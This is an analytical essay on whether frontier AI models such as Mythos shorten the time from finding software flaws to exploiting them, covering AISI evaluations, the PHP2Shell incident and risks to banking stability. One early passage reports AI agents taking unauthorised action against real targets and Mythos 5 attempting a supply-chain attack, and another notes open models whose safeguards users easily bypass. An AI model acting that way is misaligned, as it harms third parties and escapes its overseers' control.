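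AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI's spending limit probably kept the scores down, since performance was still rising when the model reached it. But these networks had no defenders either, whereas a large bank employs people to watch for intruders.

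Later in 2026, during a routine test, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations rather than simulated targets. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software or services the target depends on. This evidence is alarming mainly because it shows a failure of control, and it doesn't measure how the model would fare against a bank's security team.

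AISI's blog places its first Mythos evaluation before a post of 20 April. The evaluation was therefore public at least nine days before the Bank closed its data on 29 April, and the Bank could have mentioned it. It was not the full validation that the Bank found lacking, because AISI had tested the model on targets it made itself and had not checked Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the stronger AISI result to Wednesday 13 May, the day before the Bank published, which was probably too late to include it.

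### Rivals, open models and successors

The Bank also assumed, in cautious terms, that more tools with advanced capabilities would appear and spread. Another had already appeared by the time AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5, between 28 April and 5 May, about a week or two before the Bank's report. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos had in April.

AISI also tracks the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both came out well above that trend. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, but two companies made the jump within weeks of each other, which suggests that Anthropic had not found something unique. The gap between Mythos and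 other models was wider on exploits. Mythos was well ahead of every other model on ExploitBench in May, and Cheng and colleagues expected models of its level to become widely available in another six to 12 months.

Open-weight models matter more for the spread of these abilities to criminals, because anyone can download one and run it privately, where its developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported that the open models were also much cheaper to run and that users could easily bypass their safeguards.

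Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. They found it significantly weaker than the best recent models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It could not reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench, but it did not refuse to help with exploits and attacks, according to The Decoder. In one of ten attempts it also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that only Mythos had managed in April. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reports. So within about four months of Anthropic's announcement, anyone with enough computing power could run Kimi K3.

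If the lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of equal ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. This date range is only an extrapolation, and Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench are a reason to expect a longer delay for exploits. The Bank's claim that advanced tools would probably spread looks right for attacks on weakly defended networks, but in July it was still a forecast for the skill that most distinguished Mythos.

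Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5, in June. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios made by the security company Irregular. Mythos Preview finished 29.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%, and Meta's Muse Spark finished none. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

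Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, shows why finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them should be assessed separately. Anthropic reports that it was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If other developers' models follow the same pattern, the ability to find flaws will spread first, and defenders will have some time to use it before the ability to exploit them is as common.

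They will also need models that can repair flaws, but progress there was less impressive. Compagna (2026) tested Fable 5, the generally available form of Mythos 5, for the security company Endor Labs on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. It produced working code in 59.8% of them but passed the security tests in only 19.0%, which put it in the middle of the company's rankings. Endor Labs sells security products, and Fable 5's safeguards may have held it back. Even so, if a model finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them securely, its users will have a longer list of known problems.

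## The time between finding a flaw and exploiting it

Banco de España's central claim in Box 5.3 was that Mythos cuts the time between identifying a flaw and its potential malicious use. When comparing Mythos with quantum computing, the bank also referred to the "delay between discovery and attack". These phrases could describe any of several intervals, and one can shrink while another stays the same or grows.

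### Three intervals

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on 1 March and builds a working exploit on 3 March. Somebody leaks the news on 30 May, the developer releases a patch on 1 June, and criminals first attack on 5 June. That gives three different intervals:

- Discovery to working exploit: two days.
- Public disclosure to first attack: six days.
- Patch release to first attack: four days.

The Bank's wording best fits the time between discovering a flaw and having a working exploit, because malicious use becomes possible once an exploit exists. Its other phrase, "discovery and attack", covers a longer period, which ends only when someone uses the exploit. The Mythos test results are mainly relevant to how long it takes to build an exploit, and they do not show how soon a criminal would attack.

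Who finds the flaw also matters a great deal. In the example, the two days did no harm because the researcher was on the developer's side and kept quiet. If a criminal had found the flaw on 1 March, every firm using the software would have been exposed from 3 March without knowing it. So a shorter time from discovery to exploit is dangerous only if an attacker finds the flaw or learns of it before firms have fixed it.

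Attackers do not announce when they find a flaw, so the interval the Bank warned about is very hard to measure. Published statistics measure from disclosure or the release of a patch, because those events have known dates.

### The exposure window

For a bank, what matters is whether attackers are ready before it has fixed the flaw. Let R be the time the bank needs to install a fix and E the time attackers need to produce a working exploit, both counted in days from disclosure. Then:

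exposure window = max(0, R − E)

The "max" makes the window zero instead of negative if the bank finishes first. R includes any wait for the developer to release a patch. The numbers below are invented.

| R (bank installs the fix) | E (attackers have an exploit) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40 days | 0 days |
| 30 days | 2 days | 28 days |
| 7 days | 2 days | 5 days |
| 7 days | −7 days | 14 days |

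The first two rows show why the Bank of Spain was worried. A bank that takes 30 days to patch a flaw is safe from attackers who need 40 days to exploit it, and it would still be safe if they needed 31. Once they need fewer than 30, each day they save adds a day of exposure. A patching routine that worked well for years can therefore become inadequate without the bank changing anything.

In the last row, attackers had an exploit a week before anyone disclosed the flaw. Faster patching still helps, but even a bank that installed the fix immediately on disclosure would have been exposed for seven days. A bank needs other protections against such attacks, including keeping its systems separate and having staff who notice intruders.

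The formula measures attackers' opportunity, which doesn't always lead to damage. Attackers may never target a particular bank, and an exploit that works on one system may fail on another. The right value of E also depends on the target, because a large bank attracts more skilled attackers than a small shop does.

### What the published figures measure

The longest series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Its "time to exploit" is the number of days from a patch's release to the start of exploitation, and it is negative when exploitation begins before the patch is available. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

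Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the source of the latest figure, interprets it to mean that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. An average cannot show that, because a few long-running secret attacks can lower it a lot. For example, if attackers first exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average would be −7 days. The real data may look quite different from this example.

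The sample is also unusual. Mandiant (2026) states that its metrics come from its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, so they exclude flaws that nobody exploited and probably lean towards serious break-ins at organisations that can afford to hire Mandiant. This makes −7 days a bad estimate for an ordinary flaw, but it is more relevant to a large bank, which is the kind of target that skilled attackers choose.

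Patching quickly is worthwhile even when the first attack comes before the patch. Help Net Security describes flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that at least two groups exploited before a patch existed and three more began exploiting after Microsoft released one. A firm that installed the patch at once would have had a good chance of escaping those three.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted newly disclosed flaws that scored at least 7 on the standard ten-point severity scale and that attackers had definitely exploited. There were 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from better detection or from more new flaws to exploit. Rapid7 also reports a fall in the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A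 median is less sensitive to extreme cases than Mandiant's average. But CISA may list a flaw well after the first attack, so part of the fall could be due to CISA listing flaws faster.

Both companies' figures end in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they cannot show whether it made attackers faster. Attackers were already fast by then, and the Bank was right that time was short. But Mandiant's average fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, when AI models still could not complete AISI's expert-level exercises, and by only six more in 2025. Most of the fall must have had causes other than AI, so much of the change the Bank feared from AI had already happened for other reasons.

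### PHP2Shell

The best test of the Bank's argument so far came in October 2026 and involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of the websites whose language is known use PHP. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without a password run instructions on a server running PHP.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of a deeper flaw while fixing a problem that the security company Quarkslab had reported in its 2024 audit of PHP. If a request used up its permitted memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The developers suspected that someone might be able to exploit this, but nobody found a way, and they gave priority to more concrete problems.

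On 30 July 2026 another security company, Calif, began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August it reported a way to use the flaw to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. OpenAI and the cloud security company Wiz then produced further methods of attack.

Calif did in 12 days what PHP's developers had not managed in two years. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) gives AI part of the credit. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because Calif's researchers were looking for ways to attack PHP, while PHP's few experts had many other duties. Mythos does not seem to have been decisive, since the PHP Foundation had used it to scan PHP earlier in the year but made the repair its top priority only after the report of 11 August.

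During the 71 days the repair took, the Foundation and the researchers kept the flaws secret and arranged for the largest web hosts to get the patches first. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the identification numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. A user of the Hacker News forum had leaked some details, apparently by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user did not know about the restrictions.

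Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes how quickly the secrecy then broke down. The PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after it announced the change, Calif mistakenly posted a video of a working attack. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, published its repaired version more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already using exploits. The Foundation called Chainguard's early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working exploit in public.

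Amazon's evidence partly supports Lorenc. The company runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and it recorded several attempts on them from about 02:00 GMT on 21 October, roughly 11 hours after the leak. It could not tell whether the attempts would have worked against real systems. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon had also recorded an attempt on 17 October, when the flaws were still supposed to be secret. Someone had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

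| Interval | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|
| Discovery to working exploit | About two years from the first signs, but 12 days from the start of Calif's audit |
| Disclosure to first attack | About 11 hours from the leak to the next recorded attempt, though one attempt came three days before the leak |
| Patch release to first attack | First recorded attempt four days before the patch |

PHP2Shell also shows that the date a flaw enters the CISA catalogue can be a misleading guide to when exploitation began. CISA added the flaws in the week of 26 October, at least five days after the patches and nine days after the first attempt that Amazon recorded. Rapid7's method would therefore date the exploitation after disclosure, although the attack began before it.

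The number of attempts grew rapidly once the patches were out. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, reported thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the time he wrote.

Far fewer attacks succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had recorded at least six successful attacks by 29 October. The next day, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls. They had not compromised any site that used WordPress, a very common program for running websites, although more than 22.6 million systems on the internet were potentially vulnerable.

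The most detailed account of successful attacks comes from the security company Dream. It found 24 compromised firewalls from a large, unnamed vendor, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 by location and software version. PHP2Shell alone did not give them full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux. They only left a way back in on 22 of the firewalls and concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation connected with the US government.

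These attacks also involved AI, though its contribution is unclear and the evidence does not show that a model wrote the exploits. Greig reports that Dream found traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and of the Chinese services DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group partly because of these traces. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs that intruders used AI agents in a separate attack on a European government body, where they obtained password data and the secrets behind its two-step logins.

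Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean that it had, or that the reaction worked. Whittaker thinks that early patching by the big hosts probably saved many servers, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because many others were still unpatched on 30 October. The flaws were also hard to exploit, and attackers had to adapt their method to each kind of system. The next flaw may be easier to exploit, so it would be a mistake to treat this outcome as proof that the alarm was unnecessary.

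### Why banks patch slowly

Banco de España advised banks to fix vulnerabilities faster but gave no figures for how long fixes take, so the 30 days in the example above is only an illustration. The reasons for delay are easier to establish, and PHP2Shell gives examples of most of them.

Banks have to test patches. The PHP developers struggled to find a repair that would not slow PHP down or break existing programs, and a bank that installs such a patch has to check its own programs too. This caution is reasonable because few of the incidents that Spanish institutions reported in 2025 were malicious, and thorough testing protects a bank against the more common kind. But if attackers get faster, waiting becomes riskier, even though a faulty patch would do no more harm than before.

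Old systems are harder to fix because there may be no patch to install. The PHP project released official fixes only for version 8.2 and later. Organisations running older versions had to upgrade, which can mean rewriting programs that depend on the old version's behaviour. R is then the length of a migration project, which could easily be months.

Banks also depend on outside suppliers. A bank that has never written any PHP may still have it inside a firewall. Someone first has to know that the PHP is there, and then the bank has to wait for the firewall's maker to adapt and release the fix. A slow supplier can therefore leave a bank with a large R even if its own staff work extremely quickly.

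Finally, banks have to keep their services running. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna all took websites offline to prepare for the PHP patches. This is a sensible way to close the exposure window without waiting for R, and a bank could do the same with a site that only provides information. But taking its payment systems offline would cause the disruption the bank wanted to prevent.

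All these delays get longer when many patches arrive at once, as they probably did after the sharp rise in published vulnerabilities that Epoch AI recorded in the spring. If more patches arrive than a bank's staff can test, some have to wait. AI can therefore lengthen the exposure window both by helping attackers build exploits sooner and by giving banks more patches to work through.

### The quality of hurried fixes

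Banks can use AI to patch faster, but Banco de España warned that using it to react more quickly creates new uncertainty about the technical quality of the fixes. It also said that banks would have to make decisions in a more agile way and, in the same box, recommended more intensive testing of new software before deployment. A bank will find it hard to follow all of this advice for an urgent patch unless it can automate much of the testing.

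A hurried fix can break something that used to work, which people usually notice quickly, or it can create a new weakness. The PHP Foundation says some of the repairs its developers considered would have opened new ways to make a server stop responding. Fear of choosing the wrong repair was one reason work on the flaw stalled for months. The Foundation calls that delay a "structural failure" and now wants the team to decide by majority instead of waiting for consensus. The worry about quality was legitimate, but it helped leave a very dangerous flaw in place for two years.

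The worst outcome for a bank may be a patch that appears to work but does not remove the flaw. Many of the repairs that Claude Fable 5 wrote in Compagna's tests were of this kind, and a bank that checked only whether its services still ran would have accepted them. If attackers need two days to exploit the flaw, and the bank installs such a patch on day 7 and a proper one on day 40, it will record five days of exposure when it was actually exposed for 38.

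More flaws turned up after the emergency release in October. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported one on 26 October that would not get an emergency patch. In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another, which could let an attacker run code if something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a user's stored session data. Once a serious flaw becomes famous, many people search the code around it and often find more, so these later flaws do not mean that the October patches were faulty. Either way, a bank has to test and install another patch.

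### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have a large advantage because they can start first. A developer can search its own code before releasing it, with full access to the source and to the people who wrote it. The PHP case shows the value of a head start, because Calif reported its exploit 67 days before the first attempt that Amazon recorded. A good repair also removes the flaw for everyone who installs it, whereas the attackers who targeted firewalls had to tailor their exploit to one product.

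The ability to build exploits also helps defenders. The PHP developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but did not treat it as urgent, because nobody could show that it was exploitable until Calif's report did. Developers choosing among thousands of possible flaws need to know which ones an attacker could use.

But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and the changed lines point to the mistake. In 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, developers wrote patches that did not make the problem obvious. Moussouris, who helped coordinate that effort, recalls that a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. In 2026, Lorenc's team at Chainguard heard from one of the researchers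 only that a PHP bug was coming, and found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model.

This weakens the defenders' head start, which depends on secrecy that is harder to keep if a vague hint is enough to reveal a flaw. Moussouris adds that each new finder might leak the flaw, and AI is producing more finders. Waiting longer before publishing would give developers more time to repair a flaw, but also give more people the chance to discover it.

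Defenders also have more work that AI cannot yet do for them. At PHP, a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. AI-assisted research had greatly increased the number of reports the security team received. Between 1 July and the October release, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. An attacker can discard bad leads and needs only one good one.

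If finding flaws is the hardest part of defence, AI should help defenders greatly, because they can search first and old software contains a limited number of mistakes. If testing and installing repairs is harder, AI mostly helps attackers for now. PHP2Shell supports the second view. Calif needed 12 days to find a working attack, the developers took 71 days to release a repair, and many servers still lacked it more than a week later.

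Defenders have more room to improve than attackers on flaws that have been disclosed, provided that their suppliers keep up. Attackers already need only two days after disclosure to exploit a flaw, so better AI can shorten that time by at most two days. A bank that now takes 30 days to patch could cut 23 days by patching in seven. This does not apply to flaws that attackers find first, because they can exploit those in secret indefinitely.

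Banco de España called the overall balance uncertain, and that still looks right for the economy as a whole. It is less uncertain for a bank that runs old software and patches slowly, because early discovery of a flaw helps little if the repair reaches the bank's systems weeks after the exploit does.

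## How cyber attacks could threaten financial stability

A bank that patches slowly gives attackers an exposure window, but one hacked bank does not by itself amount to a financial crisis. Banco de España describes two routes by which the trouble could spread. On the fast route, attackers exploit a flaw in technology that many firms share. Payments slow down or stop, people lose confidence and move their money, and banks run short of liquidity, meaning cash and assets that they can quickly turn into cash. On the slow route, repeated attacks reduce banks' profits until the banks are less able to withstand another shock. Researchers have good evidence for the early steps of the fast route, but almost none for the last, in which the whole system runs short of liquidity rather than money just moving from one bank to another.

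### Shared technology

Suppose a country has ten banks, and each has a 2% chance of suffering a serious attack in a given year. If every bank runs its own software with its own flaws, the attacks are independent, and the chance that five or more banks are hit in the same year is about 0.00007%. Now suppose all ten run the same program, and whether attackers get in depends on a single flaw in it. The chance that all ten are hit together is then 2%, about 27,000 times higher.

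The average number of banks attacked per year is the same in both cases. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find a 2% risk at each and might never notice the difference.

The 2% is an upper limit, because some banks may have installed the patch earlier or set up the program in a way that blocks the attack. For instance, the attackers who used PHP2Shell had to adapt their method to each kind of system. Real banks are somewhere between the two extremes, but even a small shared risk makes attacks on many banks at once much more likely. If the common flaw accounted for only 0.1 percentage points of each bank's 2%, the chance of attacks on five or more banks would still be about one in a thousand.

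Banks shared operating systems and suppliers long before Mythos, but AI could increase the number of banks an attacker can target at once. The group that attacked firewalls in October eventually focused on only two targets, partly because breaking into a network and exploring it takes work. If AI agents did that work, the same group could pursue many more targets at the same time. The danger is greatest when attackers act before most banks have installed the patch.

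Criminals have already exploited a shared flaw on a large scale without advanced AI. In May and June 2023 they used a zero-day vulnerability in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to attack more than 2,500 organisations. The attacks affected 66 million people, and the victims included many financial firms, according to Rodríguez Fernández. But the criminals wanted data and did not stop banks from operating.

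An accident in 2024 came closer to the kind of failure that worries the Bank. On 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Rodríguez Fernández reports that the company had about 24,000 customers, including some 60% of the 500 largest US companies. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the clean-up took days. Delta Air Lines lost about $500 million, and the analytics firm Parametrix estimated the losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

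The effect on finance was much milder. Some banks and brokers had service problems, but the main payment systems and stock exchanges kept running, and no bank run followed. A shared failure can therefore be very expensive for the economy without becoming a financial crisis.

An attack could be worse than the CrowdStrike accident. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and said so within hours, and customers had no reason to fear that somebody had stolen their money or was about to strike again. An attacker could choose a day when markets were already under stress, and banks might need weeks to find out what the intruders had accessed or changed.

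The accident also complicates the advice to fix flaws faster. CrowdStrike's product updates itself quickly on a huge number of machines because new threats appear quickly, and the faulty update spread just as fast. If every bank installed an urgent patch within hours, attackers would have less time to exploit the flaw, but a mistake in the patch would affect all the banks at once.

### When payments stop

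The best evidence on what follows an attack comes from *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025), which studies a real attack lasting several days on a company that provided core technology to some US banks. The paper does not name the company or give the date. When the company discovered the attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual way of sending payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks.

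The researchers used confidential records of individual payments to compare banks that depended on the company with banks that did not, before and during the attack. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all banks equally. An earlier version of the study, Kotidis and Schreft (2023), reports that on the first day the company's customers sent 33% fewer payments than the other banks, and 46% less by value. The gap narrowed over the following days.

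This severely harmed those banks, yet it disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments on the first day. One reason is that the largest American banks usually connect to Fedwire directly, and ten banks account for 60% of its payments. The company's customers were fairly large on average, but they were not central to the system.

The other reason is that people found ways around the problem. The affected banks switched to Fedwire's slower, more manual methods of sending payments, though not smoothly, because staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove their identity. Without this switch, the attack would have disrupted about 0.7% of payments. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, which let the affected banks send 6% more by value on the first day. They used the extra time for their larger payments. On the last day the company restored service to many of its customers,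 which cut the number of disrupted payments that day by 62%.

Even so, the trouble reached banks that had never used the company. Banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so when the company's customers paid late, other banks ran short. Kotidis and Schreft measured how much each of these banks normally depended on payments from the company's customers. For every 1% increase in that dependence, the bank received 0.7% less from them on the first day. Smaller banks tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. They also sent more payments in the evening, which mostly kept the shortage from spreading to a third group of banks.

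The study supports the Bank of Spain's claim that an attack on one supplier can cause liquidity stress well beyond that supplier's customers. The stress was successfully contained, but this depended on Fedwire itself working normally. The Bank specifically mentions flaws in critical components of payment systems. If attackers disabled the central system, manual access and longer opening hours would not help much.

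The study also shows that emergency central bank loans protect only some banks. The loans helped banks that were waiting for money, but they would not have helped the company's own customers, which had money but could not easily send it.

A simulation suggests that a cyber attack could do far more damage than the real one did. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that an attack impairing one of the five most active US banks would affect 38% of the payment network on average, Fox News reported. The estimated damage is greater partly because they modelled an attack on the centre of the network, which the real one missed. But Kotidis and Schreft object that the spread of damage in such exercises depends on assumptions about how banks react, with no continuity plans in place. Those plans more than halved the damage in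 the real case, so 38% is better understood as a measure of how much could go wrong than as a forecast.

A later Federal Reserve study estimated the affected firms' losses in scenarios where a catastrophic attack hits the service providers that large institutions use (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025, *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers*). Losses were up to about 60 times those of a routine incident, mostly from interrupted business. Restoring a provider's service quickly is therefore important for limiting losses as well as for keeping payments flowing.

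### Depositors and confidence

A bank makes long-term loans with money that its depositors can withdraw at any time. If too many of them want it back at the same time, the bank can fail even if its loans are good. Silicon Valley Bank in California lost $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023, and customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. No cyber attack was involved, but the case shows how little time a bank may have to respond once its customers are frightened.

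Banco de España writes that cyber attacks can also make people move their money to banks they consider safer, even if those banks are not. It cites *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, in which Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas identified 16 attacks between 2005 and 2017 where outsiders stole customers' data from an American bank with assets of up to $10 billion. They compared the branches of each hacked bank with branches of similarly sized banks in the same county, over the three years before and after the attack.

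In the working-paper version, deposits at the hacked banks' branches grew by about 20 percentage points less than at the others. Depositors did not react this way to data breaches that arose from a bank's everyday operations, which suggests they were worried about its defences against outsiders. The reaction was stronger among depositors who probably knew less about cyber risk.

Much of the money went to large banks nearby. Small banks that had not been hacked did not gain. The journal version of *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets* adds that hacked large banks did not suffer the same fall in deposit growth. Its explanation is that depositors doubt whether small banks can afford adequate security.

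The study covers only sixteen attacks, and because it follows deposits over years, it describes a gradual loss of business rather than a run. *Ruffle Feathers*, a newer study presented in July 2026, covers attacks on US banks from 2010 to 2023 and also finds that deposits leave the attacked bank's branches while competitors in the same county gain. Emily Wang found that insured deposits often dip in the quarter when a breach becomes public, according to Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches*. Deposit insurance would repay these customers if the bank failed, so their reaction fits the Bank of Spain's remark that fear need not be objectively justified.

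However, some evidence suggests that a cyber attack need not weaken a bank permanently. Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, found that during the American banking crisis of 2023, the shares of banks that had previously suffered cyber attacks did better than those of other banks. They think supervisors had been stricter with the attacked banks, which left these banks less exposed to the weaknesses behind the crisis. The study offers little evidence about the days after an attack, when a run would happen.

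All the deposit studies concern attacks on individual banks, and those that track where withdrawn deposits went find that they moved to other banks. This hurts the attacked bank but leaves total deposits roughly unchanged. If many banks were attacked at once, customers would have no obviously safer bank to choose. They might therefore leave their money where it is, or they might try to withdraw cash or buy other assets, which would drain the whole system. We can't tell from these studies which they would do, because no such attack happened in the periods covered.

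Large groups dominate Spanish banking, so most Spanish customers use the kind of bank where the American researchers found no slowdown in deposit growth. That is mildly reassuring if we assume that Spanish depositors behave like American ones and that customers react to being locked out of their accounts as they do to data theft. I think the second assumption is more likely to be wrong, because a customer who cannot pay the rent has a much more urgent reason to change banks than one whose address has leaked.

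### What a crisis would require

According to Banco de España, cyber attacks could cause a systemic crisis only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or providers that much of the financial sector uses. They would also have to undermine confidence in enough institutions or financial instruments to affect the whole system. Past incidents have met some of these conditions.

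| Incident | Many firms at once? | Effect on finance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, 2023 | Yes, more than 2,500 organisations | Stolen data | Attacks over May and June |
| Ransomware at the Chinese bank ICBC, 2023 | No, one bank | Disrupted settlement of over $9 billion in assets backed by US government debt | 8 and 9 November |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, about 8.5 million computers | Trouble with some services | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs |
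| US technology provider, date secret | Yes, the provider's customers | Customers' payments down 46% by value on the first day | Several days |

The attack on the American provider came closest to causing a crisis. It was severe for its victims and lasted for days, but it did not hit the banks that make most of the payments. An attacker trying to cause a crisis would have to hit as widely as the CrowdStrike failure and as severely as the attack on the provider, and then keep the banks from recovering.

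AI makes it easier to attack many firms at once, because it speeds up exploitation and agents are cheap to run. Its ability to chain exploits could also make each attack more severe. How long the damage lasts depends much more on whether the victims have clean backups, alternative ways of working and staff who have practised using them. Attackers could prolong a crisis by returning through a second flaw while a bank was still repairing the first, and a model that finds flaws quickly would make that easier. But Mythos's test results come mostly from undefended targets, so they are not evidence that it could do this against a large bank.

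### The slower route through profits

Cyber attacks could weaken banks even without causing a panic. Banco de España expects that severe and recurrent incidents would force banks to spend more on security and could raise the cost of some of their funding. Such incidents could also damage companies with bank loans, and those companies might then have trouble repaying.

Security is already a considerable expense. Gogolin and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that US banks spent more than 10% of their technology budgets on it, or about $2,300 per employee. Large banks can afford this more easily than small ones. The same study found that hacked banks raised the interest rates they paid on deposits, which supports the point about funding. Although the Bank of Spain does not mention it, the study also found that hacked banks received as many mortgage applications as before,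 but from riskier borrowers, and had to make riskier loans to keep their approval rates unchanged.

The Bank relies on two studies of companies as evidence of the damage to borrowers: *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* by Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun, and *Hacking Corporate Reputations* by Akey, Lewellen, Liskovich and Schiller. According to the Bank, both show that companies more exposed to cyber attacks tend to be less profitable. Bad management could explain part of this association, since it might both lower profits and weaken security. The Bank itself adds the inference from lower profits to losses on loans, which is a big step because most companies that have a bad year still repay their debts.

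This route also looks slow given the sums involved. Rodríguez Fernández reports that the International Monetary Fund has estimated that the loss a financial firm might suffer once in ten years could reach $2.2 billion, up from about $300 million in 2017. That would ruin a small bank, but it is less than 0.05% of the Spanish banking system's €4.5 trillion in assets. The Bank claims only that lower profits would leave banks less resilient to other shocks, and the evidence is consistent with that.

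### What the Spanish record can show

There has been little sign of any of this in Spain so far. Only nine of the 92 significant technology incidents that institutions reported for 2025 were malicious. Banco de España's *Risk analysis* (2026) explains that institutions must report only incidents that meet certain criteria and thresholds under European rules, so the figure leaves out the many minor attacks that banks deal with every day.

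Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute, INCIBE, uses a broader count. It handled 122,223 incidents of all kinds in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Of these, 401 affected operators that the law treats as essential or important, and banking accounted for 34% of those, the largest share of any sector, according to Rodríguez Fernández. That is about 136 incidents. The two counts use different definitions, so they need not conflict, but the earlier figure of nine clearly doesn't include every attack on a Spanish bank.

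Neither count is much help in estimating the risk of a common failure. In the example of the ten banks, if attacks are independent, about 82% of years pass without one. If attacks come only through a single shared flaw, 98% of years pass without one, and in the other 2% all ten banks are attacked together. A year without attacks is therefore slightly more likely in the more dangerous case. The 2025 figures are good evidence that malicious incidents were not a serious everyday problem for Spanish banks, but they cannot show that a rare, simultaneous attack is unlikely.

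The non-malicious incidents may also show how banks cope when something they all depend on fails. External events were among the most common types in 2025, and on 28 April that year a blackout cut off electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal. The Bank does not say how many of the reports concerned the blackout, but the blackout was a real test of this kind, and it did not lead to a financial crisis.

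### Later European warnings

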